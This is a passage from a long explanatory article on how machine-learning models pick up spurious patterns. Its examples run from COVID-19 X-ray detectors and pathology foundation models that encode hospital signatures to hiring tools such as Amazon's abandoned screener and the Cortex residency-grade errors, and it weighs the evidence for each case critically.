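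DeGrave said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that developers tended to share instructions for building their models instead of the trained models. The team therefore built a representative model and hundreds of variants to study in place of the published detectors. The results show what the common method tends to produce, but not how badly any particular published detector would have done.

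### Simpler models and different labels

A network can perform worse at a new hospital for reasons other than a spurious pattern, so the team tested several. To check whether the network was too flexible, they replaced it with AlexNet, an older design with far fewer layers, and with a logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features. The regression used 1,024 features from a network that was trained on ordinary photographs and that the team did not retrain. These models had external AUCs between 0.49 and 0.70, no better than the original network's.

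This contradicts the common advice to prefer a simpler model when a complicated one does badly on new data. That advice suits a model that has memorised its training examples. Here the spurious pattern was easy to detect and nearly always matched the correct label, so it was as useful to a simple model as to a complicated one. The logistic regression is a better test of this than AlexNet, which has fewer layers than DenseNet-121 but several times as many parameters. DeGrave and colleagues note that Sagawa and colleagues' results on network size involved reweighting, which the COVID-19 detectors did not use.

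The team also trained a version of DenseNet-121 to predict only COVID-19, because the original also predicted 14 other findings. Its external AUCs were 0.74 and 0.62, which was again no improvement.

Another possible cause was that the labels meant different things in the two datasets. Scientific papers tend to print X-rays with visible signs of disease, so the GitHub images probably showed such signs. In the Spanish collection, "positive" meant a positive laboratory test, and some of those patients may have had clear lungs. A network could learn real signs of COVID-19 from one dataset, and its predictions could still fail to match the labels in the other.

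To check whether different labels explained the drop from internal to external AUC, the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted possible signs of COVID-19. For a network trained on Dataset II, the internal AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.973 and the external AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.74. Different labels may therefore explain a little of the drop, but most of it remained.

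### From saliency maps to edited X-rays

The team then looked for the patterns, starting with saliency maps. They made these with Expected Gradients, a method that gradually changes a reference X-ray into the one under study and adds up how much each pixel's change affects the model's output. It averages the results over many reference X-rays from patients without COVID-19.

Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted side markers, arrows that authors had drawn on published images, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in these places. To test the maps, the team replaced the top-ranked 10% of pixels in 100 images. This changed the output more than replacing random pixels did.

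A saliency map shows where a network is sensitive, but not what it detects there. For that, the team trained generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. A generator *G* turned negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, and a second generator *F* did the reverse. To keep them from simply inventing a new patient, training also penalised any difference between an original image and the same image after a round trip through both:

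$$L_{\text{cycle}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(G(x)) - x\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(F(y)) - y\rVert_1$$

Here *x* is a negative X-ray, *y* is a positive one, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between pixels.

To make a healthy X-ray look positive, the generator clouded the lungs, which is a genuine sign of COVID-19. It also often added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The detectors reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so the generator had changed features they relied on. But because it changed the lungs and the markers together, this test can't separate their effects.

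In the last check, the team edited the X-rays one feature at a time. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. In another image, they moved the shoulders up into the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive images. The table gives the predicted probability of COVID-19 for the paper's illustrated examples, converted from log odds.

| Edit | Before | After |
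|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray receives the positive one's marker | about 1 in a million | 50% |
| Positive X-ray receives the negative one's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders of a negative X-ray moved to the top corners | 0.001% | 0.8% |

For comparison, they made 1,000 similar edits with random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker edit did, and only about four in 1,000 raised either negative image's score as much as that edit did.

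The marker therefore affects the output directly, which the knee X-ray study could not show for the clinic or the make of the machine. But the marker was only one of several clues the detector used. The detector still rated the positive X-ray as almost certainly positive without its original marker, so covering the markers would not have fixed the detector.

### How a spurious pattern passes an external test

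The usual safeguard against spurious patterns is to test a model on images from another hospital. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) recommends this, and cites a review in which only 6% of 516 medical imaging studies had done so. In the COVID-19 study, such a test revealed problems in a detector that had looked almost perfect. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that passing the test is not enough, because both hospitals may share a spurious pattern, as in the earlier portable machine example.

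They trained networks to recognise the patient's sex and the direction the X-rays passed through the body. On images from the other dataset, the AUC was never below 0.949, so a COVID-19 detector could use both clues at a new hospital. They conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from signs of disease, since about half of it disappeared on external data and patterns shared between the datasets may account for some of the rest.

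Their figures for the collections suggest that these two clues contributed little to the external scores. A clue raises an external score only if it is related to the diagnosis in the same way in both datasets. Men were somewhat more common among the positive images in both, but in Dataset II sex alone would give an AUC of only about 0.54. The direction of the X-rays was a stronger clue in Dataset II, with an AUC of about 0.77, because they passed from front to back in 58% of the positive images and 5% of the negative ones. In Dataset I the relationship was reversed, at 26% of the GitHub images and 40% of the NIH images, so a network that learned this clue from the Spanish images in Dataset II would have scored lower on Dataset I because of it. Patient positioning is a better candidate because it differed in the same way in both datasets. However, the team didn't measure how much of the external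 score it explains, so their estimate that such clues account for a minority of the score is plausible but unproven.

Chest drains are a clearer example of a pattern that hospitals share. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so they appear on many X-rays of patients with that diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier DenseNet-121 that had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. Other researchers found the same pattern in X-rays from Stanford.

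Because hospitals everywhere use drains, a model that detects drains instead of disease can pass repeated tests on data from other hospitals. It is least reliable, however, for untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Scoring patients without drains separately is a better test, but someone must first suspect that the model relies on drains.

### Collecting both groups at the same hospitals

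DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that changing the network's design made little difference compared with improving the data. They recommended that each hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) tested a dataset of that kind in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They trained one network on COVIDx, a public collection from the project that built COVID-Net, a well-known detector, and another on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where patients with and without COVID-19 had come to the same hospitals in the same months of 2020.

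| Training data | Internal test | Wisconsin | Spain | Public collection from several institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Part of the problem with COVIDx was that its positive and negative images differed in sharpness. A network trained only to recognise differences in sharpness between disease-free X-rays could separate the COVIDx positives from the negatives with an AUC of 0.84. Cropping out the markers, or even everything except the lungs, would not remove this clue, because sharpness affects the whole image.

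The Henry Ford network's steady scores across four places are much better evidence that it detects COVID-19 than a perfect internal score would be, although the X-rays from all four could still share a misleading pattern, such as the patients' age. The scores also suggest that COVID-19 is hard to recognise on an X-ray, and that a score near 1.00 should have aroused suspicion.

The early detectors probably did little direct harm. The Allen School reported evidence that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, but said it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

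### Chest X-ray models in 2025 and 2026

Recent models for common chest findings keep much more of their performance at new hospitals than the COVID-19 detectors did. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on the NIH archive and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. On the eight findings shared by the NIH and Stanford collections, the DenseNet-121's average AUC fell from 0.857 on NIH images to 0.824 at Stanford. On the ten findings used for the Hanoi comparison, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893. The transformer's scores changed similarly.

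Better labels could explain the rise, so it doesn't show that the network reads Vietnamese X-rays better. Five radiologists had agreed on the labels in Hanoi, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports, with many errors. A network that reads an X-ray correctly can therefore lose points on the NIH test because the label is wrong.

The cut-offs transferred much worse than the rankings. A cut-off is the score above which a hospital counts a finding as present, and the team chose the cut-offs on NIH images. For oedema, fluid in the lungs, the DenseNet-121 caught 42% of cases at the NIH but only one of 121 at Stanford. For an enlarged heart, the share fell from 41% to 14%. The network still ranked Stanford patients well for both findings, with AUCs above 0.82. If every score at a new hospital is lower by the same amount, the order of the patients and the AUC stay the same,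 but fewer patients can reach the old cut-off. A hospital can correct this by setting new cut-offs on a sample of its own patients. New cut-offs would not have fixed the COVID-19 detectors, because their rankings had failed.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps could help doctors spot wrong predictions. On a set of Stanford images, the brightest point of the DenseNet-121's map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings, compared with a hit rate of 88.8% for other radiologists. Maps for false alarms were usually as concentrated on the chest as those for correct findings. The team also used the network's confidence to build an error detector, which they fitted on NIH images. Adding a measure from the saliency map raised the detector's AUC by at most 0.011 at any hospital. Refitting the detector with labelled cases from each hospital made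 the measure somewhat useful for detecting missed findings, with an AUC gain of up to 0.052 at Stanford, but not for detecting false alarms.

This doesn't undermine DeGrave and colleagues' use of saliency maps, because the team looked for patterns across many images and then tested those patterns by editing X-rays. Janizek told the Allen School that a detector may seem to behave well on a few images and that its problems appear only across many. The new results concern a doctor looking at one patient's map, which gives little protection when used that way.

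Newer architectures have not removed the problem either. Pedersen and colleagues cite tests on four large X-ray collections in which no architecture was consistently robust to a change of source. They also probed the layers of MedCLIP, a model trained on images and medical text, using Boland and colleagues' method. For a collapsed lung, the AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in the earlier network. Errors in the data may hide part of the gap, because three of the five X-rays they inspected were labelled "no drain" although a drain was visible. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) points out that models trained on reports may also learn new shortcuts, since a hospital's images and reports can reflect the same local habits.

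Many external tests are still too small or too unusual to support firm conclusions. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a system that writes X-ray reports. The system did substantially worse at a hospital in China, but it was tested there on only 22 examinations. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition for chest X-ray models, the organisers warn against taking their external results as proof that models now work across hospitals. Scoliosis, a curved spine, appeared in 245 of the 305 images in their internal test, so the two tests differed in much more than the hospital. *RoentMod* still lists poor performance on unfamiliar data among the reasons for slow clinical adoption.

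Researchers have also continued to build COVID-19 detectors. In *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026), Masoomi, Al-Kandari and colleagues trained a network to distinguish COVID-19, other viral pneumonia and normal lungs, using four public collections that included the GitHub and NIH images from Dataset I. Its accuracy was 96.8% on the validation images and 93.7% on 320 X-rays from a hospital in Kuwait and its affiliated clinics.

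That is a far smaller drop than in 2020, and since all three groups in Kuwait came from the same health service, the network could not have scored well there just by recognising which collection an image came from. But the team had excluded unclear diagnoses and images with obscured lungs, which made the task easier. They also report that validation accuracy reached only about 91% during training, which is hard to reconcile with 96.8%. They have not yet tested what happens when they remove the markers, the borders or everything outside the lungs, so the network may be relying on a pattern that the Kuwait images share with the public collections.

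Some researchers still draw their training and test images from one mixed collection. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) did so in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, where they penalised a network for attending to areas outside the lungs. Its F1 score rose from 0.899 to 0.931. However, the images came from many hospitals and datasets, and the penalty does not address differences in sharpness or contrast within the lungs. The team also describes enlarging the smaller classes with flipped, rotated and blurred copies before dividing the images in half, so altered copies of the same X-ray could have been in both the training and test sets.

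## Medical images that reveal the clinic and the machine

A chest X-ray can reveal which hospital took it through a metal token in the corner. Other medical images reveal their source through colour or noise, which cropping can't remove. To diagnose cancer, for example, laboratories cut tissue into thin slices, stain them with dyes and scan them at high magnification. Each laboratory's dyes, methods and scanner make its slides look slightly different throughout from those of other laboratories, and a network can use these differences to recognise where a slide came from.

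### Lung cancers with one type missing

*Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* (Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi, 2026) tested whether networks use such differences to distinguish two common types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection with material from 156 medical centres.

The team trained each network twice, first on slides from several centres other than the test centre, and then with the test centre's slides of only one of the two cancer types added. After each run, they counted the errors on the same test images, which all came from the test centre and showed the two cancers in nearly equal numbers.

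If a network recognises cancers by their cells, training it on more of a centre's slides of one cancer type should not make it worse at recognising another type from that centre. But if it recognises the staining, it may learn that this centre's slides always show the first type, and it will then misclassify the other. The paper's worked example uses the network EfficientNet-B0 and a centre called Asterand.

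| Cancer type | Errors with no Asterand slides in training | Errors after adding Asterand's squamous slides |
|---|---|---|
| Adenocarcinoma (still missing) | 48 of 256 (19%) | 198 of 256 (77%) |
| Squamous cell carcinoma (now included) | 149 of 257 (58%) | 2 of 257 (1%) |

Errors on Asterand's adenocarcinomas rose fourfold, although the network had been trained on more Asterand slides than before. Total errors rose only from 197 to 200 out of 513, so an overall accuracy score would not have revealed the shift.

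The team's measure, the "deceptive signal", compares the changes in the two error rates. Let *F* be the error rate when training includes nothing from the centre, and *P* the error rate after the team adds one type:

$$S = (P_{\text{missing}} - F_{\text{missing}}) - (P_{\text{included}} - F_{\text{included}})$$

With more than two types, the second bracket is an average over the included types. *S* ranges from −2 to 2, and 0 means that the added slides changed both error rates equally. In the example, *S* is (0.77 − 0.19) − (0.01 − 0.58) = 1.15.

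Kheiri and colleagues tested three convolutional networks pre-trained on ordinary photographs, adjusting only the last layers of each. They ran ten tests per network, varying the centres and the missing types, and repeated each test five times. Each test used slides from three, four or five centres. The table gives averages calculated from their error rates.

| Network | Rise in errors on the missing type | Fall in errors on the included type | Average signal | Range of signals |
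|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 27 points | 26 points | 0.53 | 0.13 to 1.01 |
| ResNet50V2 | 24 points | 27 points | 0.51 | 0.18 to 0.73 |
| DenseNet121 | 29 points | 29 points | 0.57 | 0.25 to 0.88 |

Errors on the missing type rose in all 30 tests, by 7 to 57 percentage points. The choice of network made little difference, and using more centres did not remove the effect. With five centres, the signals were still between 0.30 and 0.76.

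The paper reports a signal of 1.15 for ResNet50V2 in one Asterand test, but its own error rates for that test give 0.37, the value used in the table above. It also says the signal often exceeds 1.0, but only one of the other 29 values does. Its worked example and summary of results are inconsistent about which cancer is which, so readers can't tell from the paper which type the networks confuse more easily.

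The signal also combines the effects of a shortcut and ordinary learning. About half of it comes from the improvement on the included type, but a network that learned only real signs of cancer would improve there too, because its training now includes that type in the centre's staining. The rise in errors on the missing type is better evidence of a shortcut, but adding slides of a single type also makes that type more common in training, which can bias a network towards predicting it at every centre. Kheiri and colleagues tested only images from that centre, so they can't distinguish this general bias from a reaction to the staining. Unless Asterand supplied far more slides than the other centres, though, the general bias seems unlikely to produce an error rate of 77% by itself.

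### Two machines of the same model

In the lung cancer test, every training slide from the centre showed the same type of cancer, so the link between centre and cancer type was as strong as it could be. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of such a link. In photoacoustic imaging, a device fires laser pulses into the body and builds a picture from the sound waves that tissue emits as it absorbs the light.

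The team examined four devices of the same commercial model but found that they differed in laser energy, sensor noise and the membrane on the probe. Broken sensors in one device also left streaks across its images. A hospital in Erlangen, Germany, had used two of the devices to scan the calves of 295 people. About half had peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries supplying the legs.

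Before training any networks, Bender and colleagues corrected the images in five steps, including filling in the broken sensors' signals and aligning the depth of the skin. This removed most of the visible differences, but a network could still identify the device with an AUC of 1.0. Even a 3 by 3 millimetre patch, about 1% of the picture, gave an AUC of 0.98 with several wavelengths of light and 0.74 with only one.

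They then trained networks to detect the artery disease, using training sets that linked device and disease to different degrees. The phi coefficient measures this link:

$$\varphi = \frac{n_{1s}\,n_{2h} - n_{1h}\,n_{2s}}{\sqrt{n_1\,n_2\,n_s\,n_h}}$$

Here $n_{1s}$ is the number of sick people scanned on device 1, $n_{2h}$ is the number of healthy people scanned on device 2, and so on. The numbers under the root are the totals for each device and for sick and healthy people. If each device scans half the people and half the people are sick overall, a φ of 0.5 means that 75% of the people scanned on one device are sick, compared with 25% on the other.

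Networks trained at that strength did well only on test images with the same link or a stronger one. Their AUC fell steadily as the link weakened or reversed, because they tended to call people sick if device 1 had scanned them and healthy if device 2 had. Networks trained on a perfect link sorted people by device alone. The bias was already visible at a φ of 0.25, where the shares would be 62.5% and 37.5%, an imbalance that can arise by chance in a small study. The networks relied on the device partly because the disease, with an AUC of only about 0.77, was much harder to recognise.

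Networks trained on data with no link between device and disease gave stable results on every test set. Their early layers still encoded the device more strongly than the disease, but their predictions did not noticeably depend on the device. The bias in the other networks therefore came from training data in which the device helped to predict the disease.

The two devices in Erlangen were different versions of the same model, and only one had the European CE mark, so the results may exaggerate how much identical machines differ. Using a single device may not avoid the problem either, because sensors wear out and clinics update their software. If a study scanned its patients first and its healthy volunteers later, a network might learn to tell early scans from late ones. Bender and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

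### Rulers, surgical ink and urgent scans

Networks can also pick up on clues left by hospital staff, and Kelly and colleagues collected several early examples in their 2019 review. One skin cancer network was more likely to call a mole malignant if the photograph showed a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside cancers. Surgical ink on the skin raised another network's melanoma scores and led to more false alarms. A hip fracture detector did better by recognising the scanner model and which scans staff had marked "urgent".

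The scanner model is the same kind of clue as the photoacoustic device. The ruler, the ink and the urgency flag differ because doctors presumably use them more often when they already suspect a problem. If a network relies on them, its predictions partly reflect the doctor's suspicion, and its test score overstates how much it would add to that doctor's judgement.

### Hospital signatures in large pathology models

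The networks in the lung cancer study had learned most of their features from everyday photographs. The dominant approach in pathology is now to build on foundation models, large networks pre-trained on huge numbers of tissue images, mostly without labels. The foundation model turns each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers, and developers then train a simple classifier on these numbers for a particular diagnosis.

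In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve foundation models with older, standard ResNets under eleven realistic image disturbances. The foundation models were consistently more robust, although the largest were no more robust than the medium-sized ones.

Foundation models for pathology can encode which hospital a slide came from. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) reports weaknesses in all 20 models tested. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the work, the models' numerical outputs were enough to identify a slide's hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy.

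An earlier study, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025), traced particular errors to this signature. The team used ten models to classify patches of tissue by organ, which in their data also identified the type of cancer. Each patch received the most common label among its nearest neighbours, the patches with the most similar numbers. For two cancers, each with slides from five centres, the team checked where the misleading neighbours came from when the label was wrong. If the centre had no effect, 20% of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. For the model Phikon-v2, the share among the closest ones was above 95%.

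A newer measure allows a comparison patch by patch. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, calculate two average distances for each patch. One is the distance to its five nearest neighbours with the same tissue type from other hospitals, $d_{\text{tissue}}$. The other is the distance to its five nearest neighbours with a different tissue type from the same hospital, $d_{\text{hospital}}$. The margin is

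$$m = \frac{d_{\text{hospital}} - d_{\text{tissue}}}{d_{\text{hospital}} + d_{\text{tissue}}}$$

A positive margin means that the model arranges the patches more by tissue than by hospital. Grisi and colleagues tested 20 pathology models on images of lymph nodes with and without cancer. The median margin ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 and was positive for 13 of the models. At 0.20, patches of different tissue from the same hospital are 1.5 times as far from a given patch as patches of matching tissue from other hospitals. A model trained on ordinary photographs had a higher median than 11 of the 20, although it was slightly worse at recognising tumours.

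According to *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026), earlier studies show that the models' features reflect hospital and scanner more prominently than biology. In these results, that is true of some models but not most. Every model had the problem to some degree, though. The hospital mattered at least as much as the tissue for 9% of patches in the best model by this count and 99% in the worst.

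### What the signature does to diagnoses

As in the photoacoustic study, the harm depends on the data used to train the final classifier. Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which they gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy. The rankings by margin and by accuracy retained had a correlation of about 0.9 on hospitals in the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 on new hospitals, where unfamiliar slides can cause errors even when the classifier uses no shortcut.

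They also tested four models that process whole slides, using prostate biopsies from two centres. Averaged over the different strengths of the link, these models lost between 6.5% and 24.5% of their performance above chance on familiar centres. For a two-way classifier with 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, the larger loss would reduce accuracy to about 80%. BIFOLD describes an example of such an error, in which a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

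Accuracy can also fall when nobody has deliberately linked hospital and diagnosis. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven networks on 14 types of soft tissue tumour. Even the best networks lost 6% to 10% of their accuracy on slides stained at other institutions. Adding a few of those slides to the classifier's training data restored much of the lost accuracy. The loss may come from unfamiliar colours rather than a misleading pattern.

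Kömen and colleagues considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors by choosing more robust models and correcting their outputs. But *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that performance still dropped between hospitals even after both standardising the stain colours and correcting the models' numbers.

In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) at the company Waiv gave ten foundation models further training to make them less sensitive to differences in scanners and stains. They measured the result with a robustness index from 0 to 1, which is higher when a patch's neighbours include more matching tissue from other hospitals and less unrelated tissue from its own hospital. The average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and performance on other pathology tasks generally improved.

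On lymph node images from hospitals not used in the further training, Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.02 to 0.70, while its predecessor, Phikon, reached only 0.24. The index has a weakness on these images because it excludes any patch with neither kind of neighbour close by. When Grisi and colleagues calculated it, fewer than half of the patches counted for each of their 20 models. The index also describes how a model arranges patches, so a higher value does not show how many wrong diagnoses the further training prevents.

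### Evidence of harm to patients

The errors in the cancer-slide and photoacoustic studies are well measured, but they did not affect anyone's treatment. The researchers worked with stored images of people whose diagnoses were already known, and in several experiments they deliberately used worse training data than a careful developer would.

Errors in clinical use depend on how widely hospitals use these models. In an October 2025 thesis summary on the BIFOLD website (2025), Jonas Dippel wrote that pathology AI had not yet moved into routine diagnosis. *Atlas 2* (2026), which presents a newer foundation model, attributes the slow spread partly to poor generalisation and robustness. By mid-2026, BIFOLD was describing foundation models as starting to support cancer detection in clinical work, so the opportunity for such errors is growing.

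Digital pathology is already routine in some places, which can make AI diagnosis look more established than it is. Wang and Odabachian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, report that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first system for diagnosing from scanned slides in 2017. With that system, a pathologist reads the slides on a screen and still makes the diagnosis. Wang and Odabachian say hospitals need studies that follow patients forward in time before relying routinely on newer models that combine images with text.

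This research has not yet shown that hospital signatures will harm patients. De Jong and colleagues warn that people with the same disease could receive different diagnoses and treatment depending on which laboratory stained their tissue. This is plausible, because the signature contributed to wrong answers in their tests. However, a wrong answer harms a patient only if it changes what doctors do, and a pathologist who looks at the same slide may catch the mistake.

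Test accuracy is also a poor guide to whether patients benefit. Kelly and colleagues cite a randomised trial of software that interpreted babies' heart rates during labour, which found no improvement in outcomes for mothers or babies. To show that a hospital signature had caused harm, investigators would need to compare a model's output in clinical use with patients' later, confirmed diagnoses. They would also need to know which laboratory and scanner produced each slide, and whether the doctor had followed the model's advice.

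## Hiring tools and the stories told about them

Researchers could test the medical networks because they had the images, the diagnoses and usually the model. Companies rarely release the data or models behind their hiring tools, so most of the well-known cases depend on what insiders, lawyers or rejected applicants told a journalist.

### People named Jared who played lacrosse

In the most repeated of these stories, a résumé screener's best predictors of success at work were being named Jared and having played high-school lacrosse. The story comes from an article by Dave Gershgorn on the news site Quartz on 22 October 2018. His source was Mark Girouard, an employment lawyer at the Minneapolis firm Nilan Johnson Lewis. One of Girouard's clients was considering the tool and wanted to know which factors it weighted. An audit identified these two factors, and the client decided not to use the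 tool.

Communications of the ACM's *Algorithmic Hiring Needs a Human Face* repeats the story and calls the tool "machine-learning-based", which could mean anything from a weighted list of words to a deep network. Neither article names the client or the vendor, or gives any data. The story is better sourced than the one about the tank detector, because it has a named firm and a known date, but it is still one lawyer's description of someone else's audit.

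Later versions of the story add details. *The Dangers of Employee Recruitment on Autopilot* (2023), by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, says without giving a source that the algorithm found many high-performing employees were called Jared. Hannah Hilligoss, a Harvard law student writing on the blog OnLabor, explains the result as copied bias, saying the algorithm selected affluent white men because most past employees fit that description.

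The number of Jareds would help to identify the fault. Suppose the tool learned from 1,000 employees, half of them rated as high performers, and that 200 first names each belonged to four people. All four people with a given name would be high performers by chance one time in 16, so about 12 names would look like perfect predictors. Relying on those names would be overfitting, and a held-out test would expose it, because other employees with those names would do no better than average.

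If nearly all of 50 Jareds had high ratings, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the name might be a proxy for sex, race or family income. If managers gave better ratings to men like themselves, the model copied their bias. If the ratings were fair but most of the Jareds happened to work in the richest sales district, the pattern was spurious. Lacrosse might even be a useful signal about a candidate. Manish Raghavan, who studies hiring algorithms, told Communications of the ACM that players may have learned teamwork, but that the sport can also be correlated with sex and race.

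Hilligoss's explanation omits a step. If 90% of the good performers and 90% of the poor ones are white men, then being a white man does not help to predict performance. A workforce of mostly white men biases the model in their favor only if the performance ratings are also biased, or if the model scores applicants by their resemblance to current employees.

### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

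The evidence about Amazon is stronger. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported the case for Reuters, citing five anonymous people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh began building software in 2014 that rated applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

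By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring models' ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Dastin doesn't say that any of the models was a neural network. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms and gave little importance to skills that most applicants listed, such as programming languages. A much simpler method that adds up a weight for each term would fit that description.

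A shortage of women among the applicants, the usual explanation for the result, is not enough by itself to produce it. Suppose 8,000 men and 2,000 women applied, and Amazon hired 10% of each. Four out of five new employees would be men, yet the word "women's" would not help a model predict who was hired. If Amazon had hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women, the word would help, and a model trained on those decisions would copy the difference.

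A model that only measured how closely a résumé resembled earlier ones would mark down "women's" in either case, because the word was rare. Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), seems to have this kind of model in mind in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, which argues that software looking for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce. It is unclear from Dastin's report which kind of model Amazon built. The models most likely copied bias, but it may have come from past decisions or only from the mix of people in the earlier résumés.

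Most retellings leave out the tool's second problem. Dastin's sources said that it often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs and that its results were almost random, which they blamed on problems with the data. Overfitting may have contributed, since a model for one job in one location could easily have had more terms to weigh than résumés to learn from.

Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but the sources said the models could still discriminate in other ways. The Dartmouth team had the same difficulty with its knee X-rays. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, after executives had lost hope in the project. The sources mentioned the near-random results as well as the bias, so the common claim that Amazon dropped the tool because it was sexist is incomplete.

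It is also unclear whether any woman missed out on a job because of the tool. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Tilleke & Gibbins write that it "selected a predominantly male workforce", a much stronger claim than any in the Reuters report.

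### The same answers in front of a different background

In 2021, journalists at the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk ran an experiment on a Munich start-up's software, which produced personality profiles of job applicants from video interviews. Its developers said it analysed voice, language, gestures and facial expressions.

Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes how the team made several hundred clips in two ways, changing only one factor at a time. An actress answered the interview questions in different outfits, using the same words and style each time. Video producers also digitally altered recordings of a varied group of volunteers. The original report's best-known examples were glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf added behind the speaker.

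The software sometimes attributed completely different character traits to the same person when the background changed. Changing the background, like swapping the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays, shows that the feature affects the output, which a correlation could not show.

The digitally altered clips are better evidence because they contain the same performance as the originals, although editing can leave traces that a network might detect. When the actress changed outfits, she couldn't repeat her performance exactly, so the software might have reacted to a slightly different smile instead of the new clothes. To rule this out, one would compare the change in the software's output with the variation between two takes in the same clothes.

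The test can't identify the fault, because it doesn't reveal how the start-up obtained its training data. If people rated the speakers' personalities from videos, they may have judged someone in front of a bookshelf to be more conscientious, and the software would have copied their prejudice. If the more conscientious speakers in the training videos happened to sit in front of bookshelves, the pattern would be spurious. Overfitting could also make the output unstable. The profiles were unreliable whichever explanation is right, but the experiment doesn't show that an employer rejected anyone because of them.

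At least one large vendor has stopped analysing images of candidates. In 2018 Dastin reported that HireVue, an American company, analysed candidates' facial expressions as well as their speech. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, later told Communications of the ACM that the company no longer used visual analysis and was phasing out a system for judging tone of voice. It still analyses what candidates say. A bookshelf can't influence a model that receives only words, but a candidate's choice of words can reveal their sex or background, as "executed" and "captured" did at Amazon.

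### Wrong grades in residency applications

A recent dispute over Cortex, software from the company Thalamus, involves both a data error and an alleged learned pattern. Cortex helps US hospitals review applications for residency, the training posts that doctors take after medical school. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) announced that three specialties would pilot Cortex before all programs using the AAMC's application service got access in July 2025.

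Medical schools use more than 40 grading scales. To make grades comparable, Cortex extracts each applicant's grades from their transcript for up to seven core clerkships (periods of supervised work in fields such as surgery). For each grade, it shows reviewers what share of students at the same school received that grade or a lower one.

In autumn 2025 some of these extracted grades were wrong. Thalamus acknowledged a small number of reports of errors in *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025). Ten days later, in *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025), it said text recognition had failed on poor or misaligned scans and denied that the cause was "AI hallucination".

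The company's own technical description makes that distinction less clear. According to Thalamus' *Methodology for creation and processing of a novel Transcript Normalization Tool* (2024, updated September 2025), a large language model uses context to read scanned transcripts, and a language model then extracts the courses and grades. A model that relies on context to read a blurred letter can produce a plausible grade that isn't on the page, so a text-recognition error can also be an AI error.

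This is still a data error, not a spurious pattern. Cortex displayed the wrong grade, but it displayed the transcript correctly, so anyone could check the grade against it. The error could occur without any learned connection between a feature of the applicant and success as a doctor.
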